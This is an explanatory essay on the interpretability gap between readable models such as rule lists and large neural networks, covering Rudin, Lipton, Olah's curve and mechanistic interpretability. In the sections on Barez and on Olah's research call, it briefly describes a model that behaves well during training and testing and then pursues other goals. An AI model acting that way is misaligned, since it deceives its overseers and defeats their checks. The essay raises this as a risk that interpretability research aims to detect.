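# The interpretability gap between models people can follow and state-of-the-art neural networks, and what it means for trust in high-stakes decisions

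## What the gap is and how it has been described

The interpretability gap is the difference between what the most capable machine-learning models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Machine learning builds a model from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Some of these models are short enough to read in a minute. The most capable ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can fully explain how one reaches an output. The gap matters most when that output informs a decision about someone's health, money or freedom.

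One model from the readable end predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, show it whole. In slightly fuller English than theirs, it runs:

1. If the person is male and 19 or 20 years old, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
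3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These lines are the whole model. Anyone can work through a case by hand. A 21-year-old with one prior offence meets none of the conditions in the first three lines, so the model predicts "no arrest", and one more prior offence would change the prediction. A reader without specialist training can also spot questionable results, such as a predicted arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record but not for a man of 18 with the same record. A model like this, whose whole computation a person can follow and check, is called an interpretable model.

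Mistral Large 4 is at the opposite end from models people can follow. The French company Mistral announced it on 6 October 2026 as a general-purpose network for text and images, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). The company says it comes close to the frontier models, the most capable networks of the day. Mistral (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 52 billion of them at each step. Reading one parameter a second without stopping would take about 33,000 years for the whole network and about 1,650 years for a single step. The reader would still learn very little, because the parameters have no labels.

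### Training, testing and what a mistake costs

The rule list and the network are still the same kind of object. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function *f* that turns an input *x* into a prediction *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where θ stands for the parameters. In the rule list, θ is a handful of ages and offence counts at which the answer changes, and in Newton's law of gravitation it is the gravitational constant. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size, and they compare a model's interpretability to the length of its shortest description. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every multiplication in it, but nobody has a description of those multiplications short enough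 to reason with.

Training sets the parameters. To train a neural network, a program feeds it examples with known answers, measures how far off its outputs are, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. To train the rule list, an algorithm called CORELS searches through possible lists.

A model might do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples back and measure performance on those, which is called held-out validation. They usually split one pool of data at random, so the held-out examples come from the same population as the training examples. Inputs from that population are on-distribution, and all others are off-distribution. For a re-arrest model fitted to records from Florida, off-distribution inputs could be defendants in another state, or in Florida after a change in policing.

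Zachary Lipton gives a toy example in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in which the only orange objects in a collection of images are basketballs. A classifier trained on these images may learn to call every orange thing a basketball. It will score well on the held-out images, where basketballs are also the only orange things, but it will mislabel a pumpkin. A pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, is a shortcut.

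The gap matters more when mistakes do more harm, so it matters less for film recommendations than for high-stakes decisions. A high-stakes decision is one in which a single error can do serious or irreversible harm, and good average performance doesn't help the person harmed. Rudin and colleagues give the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending.

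People call models like COMPAS black boxes. Rudin and colleagues define a black box as a model whose formula is either too complicated for any human to understand or kept secret by its owner. Publishing the formula removes only the secrecy. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, which means the company releases the trained parameters for others to run, but it is still a black box because its formula is too complicated to understand.

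### What it takes to follow a model

Lipton distinguishes three possible meanings of the claim that a person can follow a model, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Simulatability is the strictest standard. A model meets it if a person can take in the whole model at once and, given an input and the parameters, work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human memory and patience are so limited that plausible thresholds can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Mistral Large 4 has roughly a hundred billion times as many parameters as the rule list, so it is not simulatable under any threshold in that range.

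Applied consistently, this test also rules out some models that are widely considered interpretable. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and people routinely cite it as the kind of model that anyone can understand. That is reasonable for a model with ten inputs, but nobody can hold one with fifty thousand in mind. The same is true of a rule list of several hundred lines or a very deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). Lipton concludes that none of these families is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very large model from any of them. A decision tree may also have thousands of branches while any one case passes through only a dozen, so a person might follow every single prediction without understanding the model as a whole.

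Decomposability is a less demanding standard. It requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, even if nobody can take in the whole model at once. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might pick out patients with a diastolic blood pressure above 150, which a doctor can understand without seeing the rest of the tree. Each input must be meaningful on its own, so a model that uses anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on these explanations even when a model is decomposable. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Without them, vaccination may act as a proxy for frailty, and the weight can wrongly suggest that vaccination raises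 the risk of flu.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. CORELS has a comparable guarantee, as its full name, "certifiably optimal rule lists", indicates. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has no such guarantee. Its methods work very well in practice, but nobody can promise in advance that they will work on a new problem. Lipton adds that humans lack all three kinds of transparency.

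The rule list meets all of these criteria. A network with a trillion parameters cannot be simulatable, but people still hope to understand it in the sense of decomposability. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out by studying its weights and internal activity, which is in effect an attempt at decomposability. Lipton distinguishes all of this from post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a model's output after training, such as a sentence of justification or a heat map of the pixels that counted most. Such an account can be useful without revealing how the model works. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually computes, and a plausible explanation can be very unfaithful.

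### Accuracy against explainability

The best-known description of the gap is a chart from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA's August 2016 call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI, presents the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems drew logical inferences over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps as an explanation. They were also expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The methods that succeeded construct their own internal representations and are much harder to explain. DARPA concluded from this history that there is an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision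 trees are the most explainable but less accurate.

The call describes this in words. The chart comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides that the programme's manager presented to prospective applicants a day later. It plots more than a dozen kinds of model by accuracy and explainability, and shows the programme's goal of developing techniques that are more explainable while keeping performance high. A label on the slide marks the explainability as "notional", and the slide gives no data for either axis. The chart therefore records what the agency believed from experience, and does not measure how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in explainability.

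Both of the chart's axes are also problematic. If Lipton is right, a family of models has no fixed place on the scale of explainability, because a tree with five branches and a tree with ten thousand belong at opposite ends. Accuracy depends on the task, which the chart leaves out. The task may matter more than the method. Rudin and colleagues call the opposition of accuracy and interpretability a false dichotomy in general, but they see a large difference between tables of meaningful entries, such as age or number of past strokes, and raw data such as pixels, which have no meaning individually.

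Gambhir and colleagues contrast interpretability with expressivity, the range of functions that a model can represent. This version of the gap is harder to dispute, because a four-line rule list plainly cannot represent everything that a large network can. Whether the extra range improves predictions depends on the task.

### Olah's curve

DARPA's chart shows interpretability falling as models improve. Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an OpenAI team studying the insides of neural networks, thought it might instead fall, rise and then fall again. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described this idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah replied that the account was "pretty accurate".

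The curve plots interpretability against the strength of the model. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand, and Olah's theory was that a mid-sized network lacks the capacity to express the concepts its task calls for, so it relies on confused substitutes. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, and they are clearest somewhere around human-level performance. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the curve falling again past that point, because the concepts stay crisp but are no longer ones that people have. A commenter asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that surpassed the best human players, would sit on the curve. In what he called wild speculation, Olah answered that it probably had abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could still learn them, though with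 more and more effort as models moved further along the curve. Hubinger was more hopeful about this last stretch and suspected that the fall would shrink or vanish if people had AI assistance in interpreting the models.

If the curve is right, the frontier models that people most want to understand might be easier to understand than the ones before them. The evidence was thin, however. Hubinger's example is that one image classifier, InceptionV1, is both stronger and more interpretable than another, AlexNet. Olah later gave more examples in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a post that revisited the curve for language models. For recognising handwritten digits, a network with no intermediate layer is easy to understand and one with a single intermediate layer is very hard. Larger networks for digits and small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably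 easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic, said he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and asked people not to take it too seriously.

Even the evidence from image classifiers may be weaker than it seems. Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post about a year after it appeared, objected that the concepts in these networks look close to human ones, but that nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. When researchers search widely enough for the images that most strongly activate a given neuron, they get bizarre pictures that don't resemble anything. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people easily understand one another's concepts, but neuroscientists still cannot identify those concepts from the wiring of a brain.

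Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, raised the first objection concerning language models. He noted that very small image networks are hard to interpret, but very small transformers (the design behind current language models) turned out to be fairly easy, and large ones are harder. The post's author wondered whether this might still fit the curve, with tiny transformers on the first slope and every current model in the valley. That is possible, but a curve with no units on either axis can fit almost any observation this way, which is a reason to give it less weight.

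Olah offered alternative explanations for his observations. The networks that were hard to interpret may have fitted the quirks of a small data set too closely, or the pattern may be specific to vision. The cause may also be superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents internally) than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. If so, the stronger image networks were easier to interpret because they happened to have less superposition, not necessarily because their concepts were clearer. Olah thought superposition was the main factor in language models.

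Later work pulls in both directions:

- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Dravid and colleagues that favours the rising part of the curve. As the network they studied grew, certain recurring groups of neurons became more selective, with each neuron closer to responding to one thing only.
- *SAIF* (2025) reports a narrow test with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that people train to split a model's internal activity into a long list of features. An autoencoder with 16,000 features got almost nothing readable out of a model with two billion parameters, while even the smallest autoencoders worked on models with eight and nine billion.
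- *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, points the other way. It notes that most detailed work has dealt with small and mid-sized models on narrow tasks, and it repeats the hypothesis that superposition gets worse in larger ones.

The *SAIF* result is weaker than it appears. An autoencoder with 65,000 features did work on the two-billion-parameter model, so the small model may have been perfectly readable with a large enough autoencoder. The largest models in *SAIF* are also less than a hundredth the size of Mistral Large 4. Olah mentioned cases in which larger models may have less superposition, which is the opposite of the survey's hypothesis, and neither hypothesis is backed by measurements of frontier models. Nobody knows which part of the curve, if any, today's largest language models are on.

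### What models do and what people know

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the interpretability gap as the disparity between what models do (their capabilities and behaviour) and what people understand of the internal mechanisms responsible. They attribute the gap to capabilities growing exponentially while methods for explaining them have lagged. Developers choose how a model learns by designing its training procedure, but this does not determine what it learns.

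Barez and colleagues warn that the gap may widen as models grow, with reasoning that nobody can trace and deceptive behaviour that nobody detects. They worry about safety measures based only on behaviour, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. They hold that neither is robust against a model that behaves well under training and testing while pursuing some other aim. If they are right, ruling out that possibility requires evidence from inside the model.

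This definition is compatible with Olah's curve being right or wrong. Larger models could have crisper concepts, and the gap could still widen if their abilities grew faster than people's understanding of them. Capability and understanding have no common unit. Benchmarks roughly measure capability, but there is no agreed measure of how much people understand about a network, which is partly why Barez and colleagues argue for standardised evaluation. The claim that the gap is widening is therefore a judgement, probably a sound one, rather than a measurement.

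### Two questions under one name

DARPA's chart compares separate models that do the same job. The gap in that comparison is how much worse the best model people can follow performs than a black box. Researchers could measure it by fitting both models to the same data, testing them on the same held-out cases, and subtracting one score from the other. Olah's curve and the Barez definition instead concern how much of a single model, the strongest available, people can explain.

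We can ask how much performance is lost by insisting on a model people can follow, or how well anyone can explain a neural network, and an answer to one question can be useless for the other. If a four-line rule list predicts re-arrest as well as any other model, a court can use the list and has no need to explain the alternatives. No comparable rule list exists for writing a computer program from a description in English, so insisting on a model people can follow would mean giving up that ability entirely. Better algorithms for finding short rule lists would not help explain the network that has it. Even a complete explanation of Mistral Large 4 would not turn it into an interpretable model. Olah hoped to translate networks into code that humans can understand, but he accepted that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, in which case a person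 could check any passage but could not hold all of it in mind.

DARPA's programme funded work on both. Its "interpretable models" strand aimed to build better models that people can read. The "deep explanation" strand aimed for neural networks with more explainable features, and the "model induction" strand aimed to approximate a black box with a simple model fitted to its inputs and outputs. Success in one strand could leave the problems in the others unsolved.

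"How much of it people can explain" is also ambiguous because it can mean an amount or a share of the total, as a commenter under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* pointed out. People can explain nearly everything that a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. In a larger one, the amount they can explain may rise while the share falls, perhaps towards zero. A researcher who counts discoveries will see steady progress, but someone who has to rely on the model for a high-stakes decision will care more about the share, because a harmful error may lie in the part that nobody has explained.

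## The case for using only models people can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes with post hoc explanations. Her two main claims are that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that an equally accurate interpretable model often exists, at least for data in tables. If no such model exists for a task, refusing the black box means giving up some accuracy, however bad the explanations are.

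Rudin thinks the meaning of interpretability depends on the field, so she offers no single test for it. She calls a model interpretable if its designers restrict its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts already know. For example, they might require that the predicted risk of a stroke never falls as the number of past strokes rises. For tabular data she often favours short models, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Her definition is looser than requiring that a person can follow the whole computation, which matters when she turns to images.

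### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

By an explanation, Rudin means a second model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs. Call the black box *f* and the explanation *g*. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose *g* gives the same output as *f* for every possible input. Then *g* can do the whole job, and anyone who understands *g* has no need of *f*.
2. If there is still a reason to keep *f*, then *g* must differ from it on some inputs.
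3. Someone reading the explanation of a single case can't tell whether that case is one of them.
4. The explanation is therefore a poor reason to trust *f*, because the reader doesn't know whether to trust *g*.

Suppose an explanation model *g* agrees with the black box *f* on 90% of cases. Then 100 out of 1,000 prisoners get an explanation that misstates what the black box predicted for them. A parole board knows this error rate, but it doesn't know whether a particular prisoner's explanation is one of the wrong ones.

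Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Anyone who can run both models can compare their outputs and find the 100 mismatches, but the other 900 explanations may still be wrong, because two models can reach the same output from different inputs. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a set of slides with the same title as the paper, Rudin reports that she and her colleagues subtracted an estimate of age's contribution to the scores, then predicted the remainder with and without race. The results were similar, which suggests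 that COMPAS may not depend on race, but outsiders can't be sure while the formula is secret. Rudin would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Rudin's argument is about explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this model never reads the current charge", can be exactly true without replacing the model. Rudin objects that partial explanations often leave out too much. She gives the example of an image classifier's heat maps for two labels, Siberian husky and transverse flute. The maps look almost the same, so they show where the relevant pixels are but not why the classifier labels the image a dog.

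### The miscalculated parole score

Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, which Rudin attributes to a typing error. Even a sound formula gives a wrong score if someone enters a wrong answer, and staff enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey. If, for illustration, each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of surveys would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99<sup>137</sup>). The rule list for re-arrest has only three entries, so at the same rate about 3% of cases would contain a mistake.

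A visible formula also lets people see whether a mistake changes the prediction. Suppose a clerk records two prior offences for a 21-year-old who has one. Under the rule list, the prediction changes from "no arrest" to "arrest", and the prisoner can easily show this to the board. The same error for a 40-year-old wouldn't change the prediction. With a secret formula, a prisoner can dispute the entry but can't show that it affected his score.

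A model people can follow also helps the judge. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to.

Rodriguez's case is evidence against secrecy more than against complexity. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Even if the published model had been too complex to follow, Rodriguez could have recalculated his score with the right answer, though he couldn't have judged whether the formula used that answer sensibly.

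### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer the black box for its accuracy. Rudin replies that for many tasks an accurate simple model probably exists, and she has a technical reason for thinking so. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all of these good models:

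*R*(*F*, ε) = { *f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ min<sub>*h*∈*F*</sub> *L*(*h*) + ε }

*F* is the class of models being considered, *L*(*f*) is the loss of *f* on the training data, such as the share of cases it gets wrong, and ε is a small margin. If the best decision tree gets 30% of cases wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 31% wrong.

The models in the set can differ greatly. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several with similar accuracy on loan-default data. Scrambling one input, an external estimate of credit risk, raised the loss by 18% for a large combination of decision trees but by only 2% for a simple weighted sum.

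Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, connect the size of the Rashomon set to the existence of simple models. They consider a complex class of models, such as deep decision trees, and a simple class inside it, such as shallow ones. They assume that every good model in the complex class has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball has a good model at its centre and therefore contains a simple one. Because the balls don't overlap, these simple models are all different. A set with room for 50 balls therefore contains at least 50 simple models that perform nearly as well as the best model.

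Semenova and her co-authors also give a numerical example. If 1% of 100,000 models are good and someone picks 526 at random to be the "simple" ones, the chance that at least one of the 526 is good is over 99%. If only 0.1% are good, it takes about 5,200 simple models to reach the same probability. They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

### Why noise helps

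Rashomon sets tend to be large when outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Two people with identical records may differ in whether the police arrest them again, perhaps because one of them found a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace a path from this noise to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain. If a model is wrong with probability *p*, the variance of its loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which grows as *p* approaches one half. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong, and then a random fifth of the recorded outcomes flip. Its error rises to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19. On a sample of 1,000 cases, the typical sampling error goes from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.
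2. The gap between training and held-out performance widens, because flexible models fit the noise as well as the pattern.
3. The analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in that simpler class are close to the best one, so an even simpler model may do about as well.

For step 4, they measured the share of good models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the model class became more complex. In a separate experiment on 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes at random, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger sets of good models is mostly experimental, without tight theoretical bounds.

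None of this guarantees that a simple model exists for a given task. In the theorems, "simple" means belonging to a smaller or less flexible class, and a model in such a class may still be unreadable to a judge. Analysts can check whether simple models lie close to complex ones for some classes, but often they can't. They can compute which models do well on a sample, but not which would do well on the whole population.

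The argument also fails when outcomes follow a complicated function with no noise, because the Rashomon set can then be tiny, as Rudin and colleagues concede. Much of what frontier models do, such as writing a program that runs correctly, seems closer to this case than to predicting re-arrest. A black box's outputs are another example, because they follow a fixed, complicated formula exactly. Replacing a black box may therefore be easier than explaining it, since a simple model may predict actual re-arrests equally well without being able to reproduce the black box's predictions.

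When many models are equally accurate, they can give different predictions for the same defendant, so his result may depend on which one the court uses. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a risk score, but it won't reassure a defendant who would have been released under another equally accurate model.

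### How a search proves that a rule list is the best

Even if a good short list exists, somebody has to find it. Older methods add one condition at a time, taking whichever helps most at that moment, and Rudin warns that they can use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. She developed CORELS with Elaine Angelino and others to find the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

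The penalty λ is the smallest reduction in error that justifies adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and works out the lowest score that any list starting with those rules could have. The table shows this for the re-arrest list, with invented figures for 1,000 people and λ = 0.01.

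| Rule added | People it applies to | Errors so far | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, aged 19 or 20: arrest | 40 | 16 | 0.016 + 0.01 = 0.026 |
| Aged 21 or 22, two or three priors: arrest | 50 | 36 | 0.036 + 0.02 = 0.056 |
| More than three priors: arrest | 250 | 126 | 0.126 + 0.03 = 0.156 |
| Everyone else: no arrest | 660 | 300 | 0.300 + 0.03 = 0.330 |

The last line is a default and carries no penalty, so the finished list has three rules and scores 0.330. The bound works because the first matching rule decides each case, and later rules can't correct its errors.

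Suppose the search reaches a list that begins "if over 40, predict arrest". This rule applies to 450 people and is wrong about 330 of them. Even if later rules classified everyone else correctly, the list would score at least 0.330 + 0.01 = 0.340, which is worse than the score of the list in the table. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with this rule. With 200 candidate rules, this one comparison eliminates nearly 40,000 lists of up to three rules.

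Other shortcuts shrink the search further. A rule that applies to fewer than ten of the 1,000 people can't prevent the ten errors needed to justify adding it. When two unfinished lists cover the same people, CORELS pursues only the more accurate one. The search ends once it has scored or discarded every possible list, so no list can score better than the best one found. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order of the search affects its speed but not the final score.

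According to *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it optimal within about ten minutes, on data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases. The proof covers only the training data, the candidate rules and the chosen λ. A standard result gives some assurance about new cases from the same population. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, state it as follows: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every model in a finite class *F* exceeds its error on *n* training cases by at most

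√( (ln |*F*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* )

With 200 candidate rules, there are about 16 million lists of up to three rules, counting both possible defaults. For δ = 0.05, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 1,000 training cases and about 3 with 10,000. The guarantee is loose for small samples, and it doesn't cover defendants from a different population than the training cases.

Researchers have also extended this kind of search to find every good model, a collection called the Rashomon set. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) adapts CORELS to do this for rule lists, and a program called TreeFARMS does it for small decision trees. On the COMPAS data, one Rashomon set contained 1,365 trees, which an expert could browse with an interactive tool.

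### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation might count as false advertising. She reads European data-protection law as requiring only an explanation, and it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate or complete.

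The rule would work only if someone looked for an interpretable model, and a company selling a black box has little reason to look hard. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, which would address part of this problem by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. A company could still put little effort into those methods, but critics could then try to beat the accuracy it published. Rudin accepts that the stronger rule could drive companies away from work that might benefit society if it were applied too broadly.

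By 2024, Rudin and colleagues were recommending interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions. They would allow a black box if it is 100% accurate, if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. The last exception could cover many cases, depending on how hard someone must first try to build an interpretable model.

### Objections

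Interpretable models can take a lot of expert work to build. Someone has to decide what counts as interpretable in the field and construct meaningful inputs, and finding a good model can be computationally hard. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. She argues that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, but admits that many organisations have no analysts with the right training.

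Rudin's best example of an interpretable model worth the effort is 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. An algorithm chose the items and their points, and doctors add up the points. For instance, brief rhythmic discharges on a brain recording add two points, and a previous seizure adds one. A total of 0 means a risk below 5%, and a total of 3 means 50%. She reports that the score cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6%, which let hospitals monitor 2.82 times as many patients. These figures show that a simple score can be useful in a hospital, but not that it is more useful than a black box would have been.

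Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text, because a short list of rules about individual pixels or words would be useless. For images, she proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to choose a label. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin says that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. But the measure of similarity comes from the network's earlier layers, which nobody can read. A person can follow only the last step, so the model is interpretable in her sense but not in the stricter one. Classifying pictures is also a much narrower task than writing an essay or a program.

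Companies object that publishing a model gives away their trade secrets. COMPAS requires an expensive licence, and few customers would pay for a short rule list, even though Rudin finds one as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model publicly, which might attract universities and charities. Some people also worry that applicants will game a formula they can see. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that raising a credit score means becoming a better borrower. This argument seems right for credit but weaker for fraud detection, where the people studying the formula want to evade it.

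A more basic objection is that trust may not require understanding at all. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers can rely on opaque methods when other methods check the results independently, and then have little need for interpretable ones. This argument applies less well to parole, because nobody finds out whether a prisoner denied release would have reoffended.

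## The case for reverse-engineering large networks

Companies already sell neural networks that can write a program from a description in English, and nobody has built an interpretable model that can do the same. The case for reverse-engineering is that people will use the most capable networks whether or not anyone understands them, so researchers should try to understand those networks as they are. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people cannot stop AI progress but can steer it, and that interpretability would help them do so.

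Amodei's company sells such networks, so he has a stake in the claim that they are coming regardless. The claim also doesn't hold everywhere. He himself notes that opacity keeps these networks out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, and that the law requires mortgage lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Using interpretable models instead, as Rudin prefers, is practical in such fields. The argument for reverse-engineering is strongest for tasks where no interpretable model performs nearly as well as a large network.

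### Problems nobody thought to test for

*Interpretability* (Olah, 2021), a call for research written for the funder Open Philanthropy, divides the safety problems of neural networks into known and unknown ones. Developers can anticipate known problems or see them in the model's behaviour, so they can test for them and train them out. Unknown problems are those nobody thought to test for. For example, a model might behave well in training and then fail in an unfamiliar setting. In the extreme case, it recognises that it is in training, behaves well until training ends, and then pursues other goals.

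Engineers catch many unknown problems in ordinary software by reading the code. A reviewer may notice that a payment program accepts negative amounts even if nobody thought to test one. Olah wants to make this kind of review possible for neural networks. He compares a network's parameters to assembly instructions, the low-level commands that a processor runs, and proposes turning the parameters back into algorithms that people can read.

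He cites an analysis of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, as evidence that this can reveal surprises. Researchers found neurons related to pregnancy, mental health and physical disability, and an "Asian culture" neuron that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more probable. Work on bias tends to focus on a few categories such as race and gender, so testers could easily have missed some of these neurons.

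Olah wants to find the unexpected, so he asks for methods that assume nothing in advance about what a network computes. He also prefers a rigorous account of a small part to a loose account of the whole. Rudin's main objection is to explaining a black box with a second model that imitates it, because the imitation must be wrong somewhere. Olah's programme avoids this objection because a reverse-engineered algorithm would describe the black box itself. Rudin could reply that a perfect description makes the original redundant, but people could use the description to check the network without replacing it.

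### Three tests of full understanding

Olah proposes three tests of whether someone fully understands a network. A toy network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, can illustrate them. Neuron A adds the inputs. Neuron B adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is A minus twice B.

| Inputs | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
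| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone might propose that A counts how many inputs are on, B detects when both are on, and the output is 1 when exactly one is on.

A researcher can test such a theory by stating what every neuron does, then proving the theory layer by layer, taking the account of the previous layer as given. In the toy network, the weights into A and B do produce a count and a detector for "both on". The next layer's output, the count minus twice the detector, is then 1 exactly when one input is on. Each check involves only neighbouring layers, so nobody has to follow the whole network at once. Olah thinks the same procedure could verify some kinds of safety claim.

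Another test is to explain every parameter. The weight on B has to be −2 because the count is 2 when both inputs are on, and the output must then be 0. Ideally, the theory also predicts what happens if someone changes a parameter. With a weight of −1, the output would be 1 whenever at least one input was on. Olah's own example is from the image classifier InceptionV1, where one neuron detects wheels and a later one detects cars. A car's wheels are underneath it, so a wheel should count towards "car" only in the lower part of the car detector's view. The theory therefore predicts that the weights between the two neurons are positive only there.

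The hardest test of a theory about a network to fake is rebuilding the network by hand from the theory alone. Someone who knows that the toy network counts its inputs and subtracts two if both are on can write down all its weights. Matching the outputs wouldn't be enough, because a network with one neuron for "only the first input is on" and another for "only the second" gives the same outputs but computes them differently.

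Olah reported that researchers had roughly passed all three tests for InceptionV1's curve circuits, which detect curved lines and have about 50,000 parameters. They had reverse-engineered about 30% of the network's neurons, but nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. Mistral Large 4 has about 20 million times as many parameters as the curve circuits. Olah himself called scale the main weakness of the approach.

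Olah hoped that researchers would find structure that shortens the work. In the early layers of vision networks, for instance, many neurons detect the same pattern at different angles, so understanding one explains the others. This can simplify a circuit by a factor of up to 50. A given safety question may also depend on only a small part of the network. In a hypothetical example, Olah imagined researchers discovering that 0.1% of a language model handles all of its social reasoning, so any deliberate attempt to mislead people would show up there. But a factor of 50 is small compared with 20 million, and the plan assumes that people can understand every feature, which Olah admitted is a large assumption.

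### Superposition

A theory of every neuron is possible only if a person can describe what each neuron does. According to Amodei, when Anthropic's researchers first looked inside language models, they found a few neurons they could describe, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

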